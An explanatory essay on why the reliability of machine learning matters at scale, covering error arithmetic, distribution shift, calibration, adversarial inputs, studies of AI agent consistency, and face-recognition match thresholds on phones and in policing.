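# Why the reliability of machine learning matters in recommender systems, face recognition and self-driving cars

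## What reliability means, and why a small error rate matters at scale

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a certain value. Nobody knows how to write such rules for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, so engineers collect many photographs, have people mark the pedestrians, and choose a flexible function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the "loss", a score for how far the function's outputs are from the marks people made. The trained function takes in a new photograph and returns a guess. Because nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, engineers can judge the guess only by how often the function was right on examples whose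 answers people already knew.

Such models now do three jobs on a very large scale. Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and advertisements each user of a social platform sees, and in what order. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026. That figure covers the messaging services Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook and Instagram (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so it is an upper limit on the audience of Meta's recommender systems.

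Face recognition software compares two images and returns a score for how alike the faces are. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, and police forces use it to look for an unknown person among stored photographs. One police search can involve as many comparisons as there are photographs in the database, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much the software is used.

In a self-driving car, several models locate nearby vehicles and people and predict how they will move. Other software, some of it also learned, steers and brakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In California alone they gave 1,528,823 rides in September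 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

All of these systems make mistakes. An error rate that looks negligible in a laboratory test can still produce a great many mistakes at such volumes, and how much they matter depends on the consequences of each one.

### Accuracy, robustness, reliability and safety

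People use these four words almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

Accuracy is the share of test cases on which a model gives the right answer. It depends on both the model and the test set, so the same model is less accurate on a harder set of photographs.

Robustness concerns small changes of the input. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a book on building products with machine learning, gives the usual formal definition. Write f for the model, d for some measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε for the largest change one cares about. The model is robust at the input x if

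f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) < ε.

A model is robust if small changes to its input don't change its answer. For example, it should still recognize a stop sign in a photograph when the sign is slightly tilted or the lens is wet. Someone has to choose d, the measure of distance between inputs, and that choice determines whether the model is robust against tilting, fog or a sticker. A robust model can still be wrong, since a function that returns "no pedestrian" for every photograph is perfectly robust. A useful model also can't be robust everywhere, because its answer must change somewhere, and two nearly identical inputs can lie on either side of that boundary.

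Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, under stated conditions and for a stated exposure, which is the number of times, or the length of time, that the system has a chance to fail. The conditions matter because a system that performs well under some may perform badly under others. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned controller that flew a racing drone round a track and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but lost easily to the human champions once the track changed a little. The exposure matters because a claim such as "air travel is 99.99999% safe" is meaningless without the words "per flight". The same study gives the risk of a fatality on commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, which means that someone who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000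 years before a fatal accident.

Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk of harm is below the level that society tolerates for that use, so no system is absolutely safe. A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or another serious harm to people. The committee counts only physical harm, whether to people, property or the environment. The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* includes any harm to individuals, the public or the environment, physical or not. This difference decides whether face recognition counts as safety-critical, because a wrongful arrest may not injure anyone, yet few people would call it a minor harm.

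An error is a wrong output from a model, whether or not it has consequences. A failure is an error that nothing downstream catches, so that the whole system does something it must not do. Suppose a car's camera model misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, a tenth of a second later, before the car has done anything. The model has made an error, but the car has not failed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's perception software kept changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Those errors became a failure when the car braked late and killed her. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the same textbook, traces the harm from a wrong prediction to what the surrounding system displays or does because of it.

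Reliable parts are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. *Safety* illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thin walls and a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs is safer for people nearby, even though its walls are less reliable than thicker ones.

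### The arithmetic of scale

If a system fails with probability p at each exposure, and there are n exposures, then

expected failures = p × n.

The same calculation works for errors if p is the error rate. A model with 99.9% accuracy errs once in a thousand decisions. If it makes a billion decisions a day, fewer than one for each of Meta's daily users, it makes 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 errors a day. If a safeguard catches 99 of every 100 errors, 10,000 failures a day remain.

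For a grave failure the more pressing question is often whether it will happen at all. The chance that one exposure passes without failure is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and n is a million, the expected number of failures is exactly one, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. About 37% of such runs have no failures, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. The runs with several failures offset those with none, which is why the average is still one.

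Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99.9% is "three nines".

| Nines | Right answers | One error in | Expected errors in a billion decisions | Chance of at least one error in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 100 | 10,000,000 | practically certain |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | practically certain |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 100,000 | practically certain |
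| 5 | 99.999% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.995% |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 million | 1,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 10 million | 100 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 100 million | 10 | 1% |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 1 billion | 1 | 0.1% |

Low error rates are also hard to prove by testing. At nine nines, the reliability in the last row, a tester would have to watch a billion decisions to expect a single error.

Personal experience is a bad guide to these numbers because one person's exposure is so small. Suppose, for illustration, that a car fails seriously once in a million rides. Someone who makes two car trips a day for fifty years makes 36,500 trips and has less than a 4% chance of experiencing such a failure. Waymo's Californian cars, at 51,000 rides a day, would have one about every twenty days. The fleet would need a failure rate of about one in 150 million rides to have a 99% chance of getting through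 a month like September 2026 without a serious failure.

The unit used to measure errors also matters. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a model that is right on 99.9% of frames still makes 36 errors an hour. If these errors are isolated and each is corrected in the next frame, they may do no harm, but 36 in a row mean that the car fails to detect a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds. Errors tend to come in runs because successive frames are nearly identical. Multiplying the per-frame error rates as if the frames were independent therefore gives a far too low estimate of the chance of missing a pedestrian for several seconds.

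There is an opposite mistake, which is to take a large count as proof of a bad system. The National Academies committee mentions that companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes since American regulators began to require such reports from self-driving firms in 2021. Without the miles driven, that number is silent about how often the cars crash. By Waymo's own data, which El Español reports, its cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the 50 million miles that Waymo adds each quarter, that makes about 34 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 189. Thirty-four injury crashes every three months is plainly a real cost, and a fleet with fewer miles would have fewer. But if the comparison holds up, scale is multiplying a benefit here along with the harm. (A base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is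 among the cases examined, can complicate such sums further, above all in police searches for a face.)

### Severity, and flaws that every copy shares

Error counts and accuracy scores treat all failures alike, even though some are more serious than others. Mistaking a child for a shadow lowers an accuracy score by the same amount as mistaking a van for a lorry.

Safety engineers therefore weigh how often a harm occurs together with how bad it is. In the simplest version, they multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the exposure and by a number for severity, then add the results. Imagine a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag once in 10,000 miles and fails to brake for a child once in 100 million miles. The needless stops are 10,000 times as common, so an engineer trying to reduce the total number of failures would work on those. But if a child's death is more than 10,000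 times as bad as a sudden stop, the failure to brake for the child adds more to the risk and should be the priority. In recommender systems, one bad recommendation seldom matters much, but there are so many views that a small harm per view could still add up to a large one. *Safety* lists social media feeds' contributions to mental health problems among the harms that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields tend to overlook.

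The severity numbers are judgements, and multiplying them can make them seem more precise than they are. The textbook advises sorting hazards into rough classes, such as "unlikely" and "very severe", and starting with the worst combinations. The National Academies committee adds that the tolerable level depends on the use, and that the same aircraft faces one standard in commercial service and another in war.

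The calculations so far have mostly assumed that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If a driving model misjudges distances in the rain, every car in the fleet that uses it has the same flaw, whereas a human driver's misjudgment is limited to that driver. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared flaw makes several units or safeguards fail at once.

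A made-up case shows how much it matters whether failures are independent. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays reporting by the news site Semafor. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a one in 4,000 chance of stopping dead in traffic on any given day. On average, one car stops a day. If the cars stop independently, more than ten stop on the same day only about once in a hundred million days. Now suppose instead that all the cars run software with the same flaw, and some condition triggers it in every car on one day in 4,000. The average is still one stopped car a day, but all 4,000 cars stop on that one day and none stop on the other 3,999.

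The formula for expected failures gives the right answer in both cases, since an average does not depend on whether the events are linked. The formula for at least one failure does not work when the cars share a flaw. The chance of a stopped car on any given day then falls from 63% to one in 4,000, so a fleet like this can run for a long time without a failure even though every car has the flaw. A shared flaw can also make the harm more severe. A city can route its traffic round one stopped car, but 4,000 stopped at once might block ambulances, and the harm could be far more than 4,000 times as great.

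Real fleets lie somewhere between the two cases. Copies of a model give the same output for the same input, but cars in Phoenix and San Francisco do not get the same input at the same moment, and a flaw that appears only at one unusual junction will affect only the cars that pass through it. Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as driving worse in the dark or when tired, so the contrast with machines is one of degree. Only data from a given fleet could show how closely its failures are correlated, but a shared flaw's exposure does grow with the fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If the software stayed the same, a flaw in today's model would then be present in about five times as many cars.

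An advantage of cars sharing a model is that engineers can send a correction to all of them, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two independent checkers that each miss one case in a thousand will both miss the same case once in a million. If the second is a copy of the first, it misses the same cases, and the rate stays at one in a thousand. In the lecture slides *Safety*, Kang therefore recommends combining models that have different biases, and sensors that work independently, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

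### How far present models fall short

The study of machine learning in safety-critical systems quoted earlier comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the United States on technical questions. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania led the study committee. According to National Academies records, its members included people from other universities, IBM and Microsoft, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and outside experts reviewed the draft. The committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and considered only physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Its findings therefore apply directly to self-driving cars, but only by analogy to news feeds and face searches.

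The National Academies committee judges that present machine learning components do not meet the standards of safety-critical engineering, even though they match or beat people at many tasks. The best accuracy it cites on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a picture, is 97.0%, an error rate of 3%. Safety-critical systems that include an algorithm are commonly expected to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee holds that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

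The comparison is rough because the 97.0% accuracy comes from a 2019 paper and is measured per picture, while the committee gives no unit for the error rate of one in a billion. But the gap is so large that better figures would hardly change the conclusion. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, cut the ImageNet error rate from 26% to under 3%, which is about three halvings. Going from 3% to one in a billion would take about 25 more.

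The committee traces the shortfall partly to training. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, and a model can achieve a low average by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University as saying that machine learning researchers have generally looked at accuracy in the average case, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas pointed out on the same occasion that a safety engineer restricts where a system may operate until it performs well enough there, whereas a machine learning researcher wants one model that works everywhere.

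Other reasons have to do with what the training examples leave out. An engineer who orders a brake writes a specification, and a tester can check the brake against it. For a learned component, the National Academies committee writes, the training examples are the specification, and no collection of them covers every combination of camera picture and laser scan. New kinds of vehicle and obstacle will eventually appear on public streets. Ideally the component would raise an alarm whenever it received something unlike its training data, but the alarm also depends on learned features, and it can miss a change in anything that never varied in the examples. Engineers can test the alarm on novelties they have thought of, but until the system is in use they cannot check whether those are typical of the ones it will encounter.

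Inspecting the model does not help much either, because nobody can identify gaps in coverage from millions of parameters. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can still change the model's output. On RobustBench, a public test of resistance to such attacks, the committee puts the best results at not much more than 70%.

As the gas tank example shows, a system can be reliable even if one of its components is not. The committee concludes that engineers must design systems that reach the required rate even though their learned components cannot. A car might carry radar in case its camera model errs, or slow down when that model's estimated uncertainty is high. *Safety* goes further and advises developers to always treat models as unreliable components. The committee is less pessimistic about the components. One of its findings calls for redesigning them to maintain a verified level of accuracy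 across their intended conditions, though elsewhere it grants that they will never be perfect. These two positions are compatible if the verified level can be well below nine nines and the rest of the system makes up the difference.

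## How learned models fail, and why test accuracy does not show it

Ball bearings fail because they wear out. A manufacturer can run a thousand of them, count the failures, and publish an hourly failure rate that will hold for other bearings of the same make under the same load. Nobody can say which bearing will fail next, but a worn one usually runs hot or noisy first, so a mechanic can replace it before it fails.

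A learned model is a fixed function, so if it misses the pedestrian in a certain photograph today, it will miss her tomorrow, and so will every copy of it. Its errors cluster on certain kinds of input, perhaps people pushing bicycles at night, and its answers for those inputs look like any others. These errors are more like a design flaw than like wear, but inspectors can't find them by comparing the model with a drawing, as they might with a mechanical part.

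A learned model's error rate depends on which inputs it gets. A pedestrian detector might err on 0.1% of daytime pictures and 5% of night-time ones. On a test set with 2% night-time pictures, its error rate would be about 0.2%. In a delivery van that does 30% of its driving in the dark, the rate would be about 1.6%, eight times as high, even though the model is the same. A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group of people.

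Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, conclude that average test accuracy measures what a system is capable of, not how reliable it is. They add that earlier evidence of reliability, including test results, may no longer apply if a developer retrains the model or changes the data or software around it.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers use to train and test a model and the data the model gets in use. Training directly constrains a model's outputs only on the training examples. The model usually gives sensible answers for inputs similar to those examples, but it may not for inputs that are very different. The usual test can't reveal this because engineers commonly make the test set by holding back part of the same collection, so the test data come from the same cameras, places and weather as the training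 data.

According to the National Academies committee, medical models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other scanners, and models that detect pneumonia and retinal disease perform poorly on data from other hospitals.

The effect has become harder to measure in the newest image models. Researchers long relied on ImageNet-C, a set of standard test pictures with added blur, noise, snow or compression. Older models were trained only on clean pictures, so these distortions were new to them. Current models train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them already blurred or compressed, so a good score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that the test resembles the training data.

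In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions so artificial that they hardly occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models on both the old and new distortions, simplifying the task to a choice among 16 kinds of object. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on the old distortions and was much lower on the new ones. The average was low partly by design, since the researchers made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess. The spread of scores is more informative, because models that scored similarly on the old test scored very differently on the new one. Among nine models with web-scale training, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 percentage points, against about 10 on other common tests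 of distribution shift.

The same experiment suggests that people are also vulnerable to distribution shift. Nineteen people sorted the distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. In earlier studies of this kind, people had done better than the models, but here the best models did at least as well as the best people.

### Rare situations

A test set can have the right cameras, streets and weather and still leave out most of the events that cause trouble, because each kind is so rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event on the road, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a horse on a slip road, and each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is roughly a year of driving for a private motorist. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, would meet about 5,000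 each quarter.

A test set recorded over 1,000 miles has a 90% chance of containing none of these events. A model that mishandled all 1,000 kinds could then get a perfect score.

Recording more miles helps, but slowly. If the events are independent, each kind has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10 million miles, so about 370 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing. Reducing the expected number of missing kinds to one takes about 69 million miles. If there are also 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, they are just as important in total, because together they too produce an odd event every 10,000 miles. But about half of them will still be missing after 69 million miles. Nobody knows how many kinds of odd event there really are, or how quickly their frequencies fall from the most common to the rarest.

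An event that is new to a model doesn't always cause an error. A driving model with no horses in its training data may still brake for one, because it brakes for any large object in the lane. An engineer would most like to know what share of new events a model handles well, but this is hard to measure because an event absent from the test set doesn't affect the score.

Pan and colleagues likewise argue that random testing may rarely include the conditions that account for most of the risk. They recommend accelerated testing, a method from mechanical engineering in which a tester might run a part hot to make it fail sooner. For a learned system, that means running many more tasks, feeding in corrupted or unbalanced data, or imposing bad weather and faulty tools. This finds weaknesses faster, but turning the results into a failure rate for normal use requires knowing how common those conditions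 are.

### Features that merely go along with the answer

If nearly all the polar bears in a training set stand on snow, snow predicts the label "polar bear" almost as well as the bear does. Training lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the label in the examples, whatever the reason for the connection. Researchers call a feature like the snow spurious, and a model's reliance on it a shortcut. If the test set comes from the same collection, its polar bears also stand on snow, so the shortcut improves the test score. The errors appear when the model is given a photo of a polar bear without snow, such as one taken in a zoo.

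*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple check, which is to cover the bear and see whether the model still gives an Arctic answer from the snow alone.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 published image models. They replaced the background behind each object with one from another class, such as putting a dog in a fish's surroundings, and measured how much accuracy fell. They also used pictures whose outline and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, to find out whether the models relied more on outline or texture.

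Models that had learned their features from unlabelled pictures, with only the last layer trained on labels, relied more on backgrounds than models trained in the ordinary way did. This was surprising because earlier researchers had mapped the image regions to which such models give the most weight, and the maps had closely followed the outlines of the objects. Hesse and colleagues infer that the maps may not reliably explain a model's answers. An engineer who saw a neatly outlined bear on one of these maps could easily have concluded that the snow did not affect the model's answer.

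### Overconfidence

Many models return a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts N predictions into B groups, called bins, by their confidence. For each bin b, write n_b for the number of predictions in it, a_b for the share that are right, and c_b for their average confidence. Then

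ECE = the sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|.

Take a model that makes 1,000 predictions at 99% confidence, of which 950 are right. All of them fall into one bin, so n_b / N is 1 and

ECE = |0.95 − 0.99| = 0.04.

The stated confidence of 99% implies 10 wrong answers in 1,000, but there were 50. A safeguard designed around the 99% would face five times as many errors as planned, even though the confidence was off by only 4 percentage points.

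ECE is an average, so, like accuracy, it can hide poor performance on some kinds of input. Suppose 500 of these predictions were for daytime pictures and all were right, while 450 of the 500 for night-time pictures were right. The ECE is still 0.04, but at night the model is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies.

Overconfidence comes partly from how models are trained. A large network can get nearly all of its training examples right, and after that, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence on those examples towards 1. The network makes more mistakes on new inputs, but its confidence tends to stay high.

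Good calibration doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. If the model above gave 95% confidence for every one of its 1,000 predictions, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find the 50 errors. For that, the model has to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, a property researchers call discrimination.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both properties in AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. One of the two sets of tasks, τ-bench, simulates an airline service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. For most agents, discarding the least confident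 answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Calibration was noticeably better on the other set, GAIA, where agents answer questions by searching the web and handling files, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident there.

The τ-bench results come from only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24, including wrong answers in the key. On any test, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that both accuracy and calibration were better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

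### Small and deliberate changes to the input

A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a model's output depends on all of them. If each number changes by an amount too small for anyone to notice, the effects on the output usually cancel out. But if somebody chooses every change to push the output in the same direction, the effects add up. Ordinary test pictures contain no such changes, so a model can have high test accuracy and still fail on pictures that do.

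The National Academies committee describes a 2018 demonstration in which a few stickers on a stop sign made a model classify it as a speed limit sign. Other researchers altered medical scans in ways that radiologists could not see but that led models to a wrong diagnosis. Hesse and colleagues found that adding altered pictures of this kind to the training data made models more resistant to such changes, but also reduced their accuracy on ordinary pictures and made accuracy more uneven between classes.

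Rewording an instruction can also make an agent do worse, even when the meaning stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction to their agents in five ways that kept the meaning. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or renamed and reformatted the data that the tools return. Most agents coped well with broken tools and new formats, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, rewording did little harm to most of the leading models, perhaps because its airline customer-service tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a different search, and its later steps then build on the mistake.

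### Does one good property bring the others?

A single score would be enough to judge models if the more accurate ones were also better calibrated and more robust. In 2023, Corso and colleagues tested this on more than 500 models, which named species in wildlife camera photographs, classified land use in satellite images, or found cancer in microscope images of tissue. Each task came with real distribution shifts, such as cameras in other places, pictures from later years, or slides from other hospitals. In a summary of the study for general readers, Corso (2023) says that slight variations in imaging can reduce a cancer detector's accuracy by 20%.

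The researchers scored five properties:

- accuracy on data like the training data
- the share of that accuracy left after a distribution shift
- the share left after a deliberate attack
- calibration
- the ability to flag inputs that have nothing to do with the task, such as a satellite image given to the species model

For most pairs of properties, a straight-line relation between the two scores accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in either one (R² below 0.2), so a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration or its resistance to attack. There were a few exceptions. Models that kept more of their accuracy under shift were also better calibrated in all three jobs, and more accurate models were slightly easier to attack.

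This independence has limits. The score for distribution shift is accuracy after the shift divided by accuracy before it, so the definition itself removes the effect of accuracy. In two of the three jobs, the models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, but they didn't lose a reliably smaller share of their accuracy. The researchers also subtracted each training method's average score before looking for correlations, so the result concerns differences among models built in similar ways.

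A comparison of methods showed that some choices improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of several models raised the overall score, which averages the five properties on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.12. Starting from a model already trained on a large general collection of pictures raised it by about 0.08. A developer can therefore improve several properties together, but still has to measure each one.

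Later work supports that reading. Hesse and colleagues looked at nine qualities, including reliance on backgrounds, and found that some training choices, above all a larger training set, improved most of them. But Li and colleagues' finding about the old distortions complicates these results, because Corso and colleagues used distortions of that type for one of their three shifts, and Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet-C as one of their measures of robustness. Some of the gain that both groups credit to larger training sets may therefore come from models having trained on similar distortions.

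### Reliability and accuracy in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether the reliability of AI agents has kept pace with their rapid rise in accuracy. Their paper first circulated in February 2026, and the revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench tasks five times. They split reliability into four dimensions and measured them in twelve ways.

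| Dimension | What the researchers measured | How newer models compare with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement; the same task often succeeds in one run and fails in another |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or instructions have new wording | Near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains for new wording |
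| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success, and whether it separates successes from failures | Clearly better calibrated; better at separating on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the breaches are | Markedly fewer breaches; wrong amounts remain the most common |

Consistency of outcomes is calculated from p, the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can have very different scores. If one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, p is 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1. If the other succeeds at each task in three runs out of five, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks it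 fails and do those themselves.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens in 1% of cases.

The measures exclude accuracy on purpose, so they don't show that agents still fail almost as often as they used to. The consistency score can even fall when an agent gets better. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in three runs out of five drops from 1 to 0.04, although it has become more reliable by the traditional engineering definition. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what range of tasks and conditions an agent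 should handle. Their results do show that agents succeed more often than they used to, but that their success isn't much more repeatable.

The study has other limits. It used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and another language model judged the safety breaches. An earlier version also miscalculated outcome consistency, as the revision acknowledges. And since the study tested agents that write text and call tools, its figures don't directly measure the reliability of face recognition or driving systems.

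Other studies of agents find similar variation from run to run. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared how many steps four coding models took when they repeated a task. The standard deviation was 17.7% of the average for Claude and 58.1% for Llama 4. But consistency in the number of steps had almost no relation to whether the runs used the same commands (a correlation of 0.14) or produced the same changes to the code.

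### The case for larger models and more data

Many developers expect these gaps to close as models and training sets grow, with good reason. Larger training sets include more kinds of rare event and more photos of polar bears away from snow. They also include inputs that would have counted as a distribution shift for a smaller set. The argument holds in the limit, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can correctly assign complete confidence to every answer.

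Hesse and colleagues found that image models trained on a version of ImageNet about ten times the standard size were better in nearly every quality than models trained on the standard set. The clearest gains were in accuracy, calibration and resistance to ordinary distortions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best models did as well as people even on distortions chosen to be unfamiliar. Rabanser and colleagues found that the calibration, robustness and safety of agents generally improve with model size.

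*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument in the extreme case, where accuracy scores are too high to separate the agents. It examines agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its outputs and in the amount of text it processed. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) cites earlier work in which the measured performance of some models fell by almost half when they had to succeed four times in a row, and reports a smaller but not negligible decline for newer models.

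The exceptions concern the properties that safety engineers most need. Image models that use the Transformer, the design behind most large models today, became easier to attack when trained on the larger training set. Larger agents were often less consistent than smaller ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger agents having more ways to solve a task. On GAIA, newer agents became better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at identifying which tasks they would fail, which a system needs to do if it hands doubtful cases to a person.

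Collecting more data also helps less when the remaining failures come from rare events. In the example of the odd events on the road, kinds that are ten times rarer take ten times as many miles to collect, and each tenfold increase in data may uncover others that are rarer still. Larger models might handle new events correctly without having seen examples of them, and their results on unfamiliar distortions suggest that they are getting better at this. But those results are accuracies in percent on a 16-way choice, which are too coarse to distinguish a model that errs on one unfamiliar input in a thousand from one that errs on one in a million.

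## Face detection and recognition on phones and in policing

Face recognition is one of the few uses of machine learning for which developers quote error rates as low as one in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on how many comparisons the software makes. A phone compares each face only with its owner's, but a police camera on a busy street compares every passer-by with thousands of people on a list. At one false match per million comparisons, the camera would raise false alerts throughout the day.

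### From a picture to a decision

A face recognition system first uses a detection model to find each face in a picture. Alignment software then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A second model turns the aligned face into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Engineers train this model on many people, with many photographs of each, until photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system calculates a similarity score for their vectors. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person.

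A common score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For vectors a and b,

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of a. If each face had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would score 0.

If the detector misses a face, perhaps because the person is looking down, the later steps cannot recognise it. A phone's owner notices this at once and tries again, but when the detector misses a wanted person in the street, the system has no record that there was a face to compare. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the wanted people who pass, and the matching steps recognise 95% of those. The system then catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, although a test of the matching steps alone would give 95%. Bad alignment is usually less serious than a missed face, but it tends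 to lower the score of a true match.

The threshold can produce two kinds of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the standard definitions. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it.

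Raising the threshold lowers the rate of false matches and raises the rate of missed matches. Suppose that comparisons of different people score 0.1 on average, comparisons of the same person score 0.7, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |
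| 0.6 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 6 |

Real scores may not follow a bell curve this closely, so testers have to measure both rates. The trade-off between the rates exists even when the scores don't follow a bell curve. To lower both at once, engineers need a better model or better photographs, which would move the two groups of scores further apart.

NIST warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so a system with a threshold of 0.64 does not require a 64% chance that two faces belong to the same person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others a scale from 0 to 100, and a new version of the same product may need a different threshold.

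### Unlocking a phone

Apple's Face ID projects more than 30,000 invisible dots onto the user's face to make a depth map, and takes an infrared picture. According to Intego, a security software company that quotes Apple's documentation, the phone turns the map and the picture into a mathematical representation and compares it with the owner's stored data.

Apple's security guide page *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed, but Apple doesn't say how much higher. A sibling is also far more likely than a random stranger to pick up the phone, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't cover some of the people most likely to try to unlock it.

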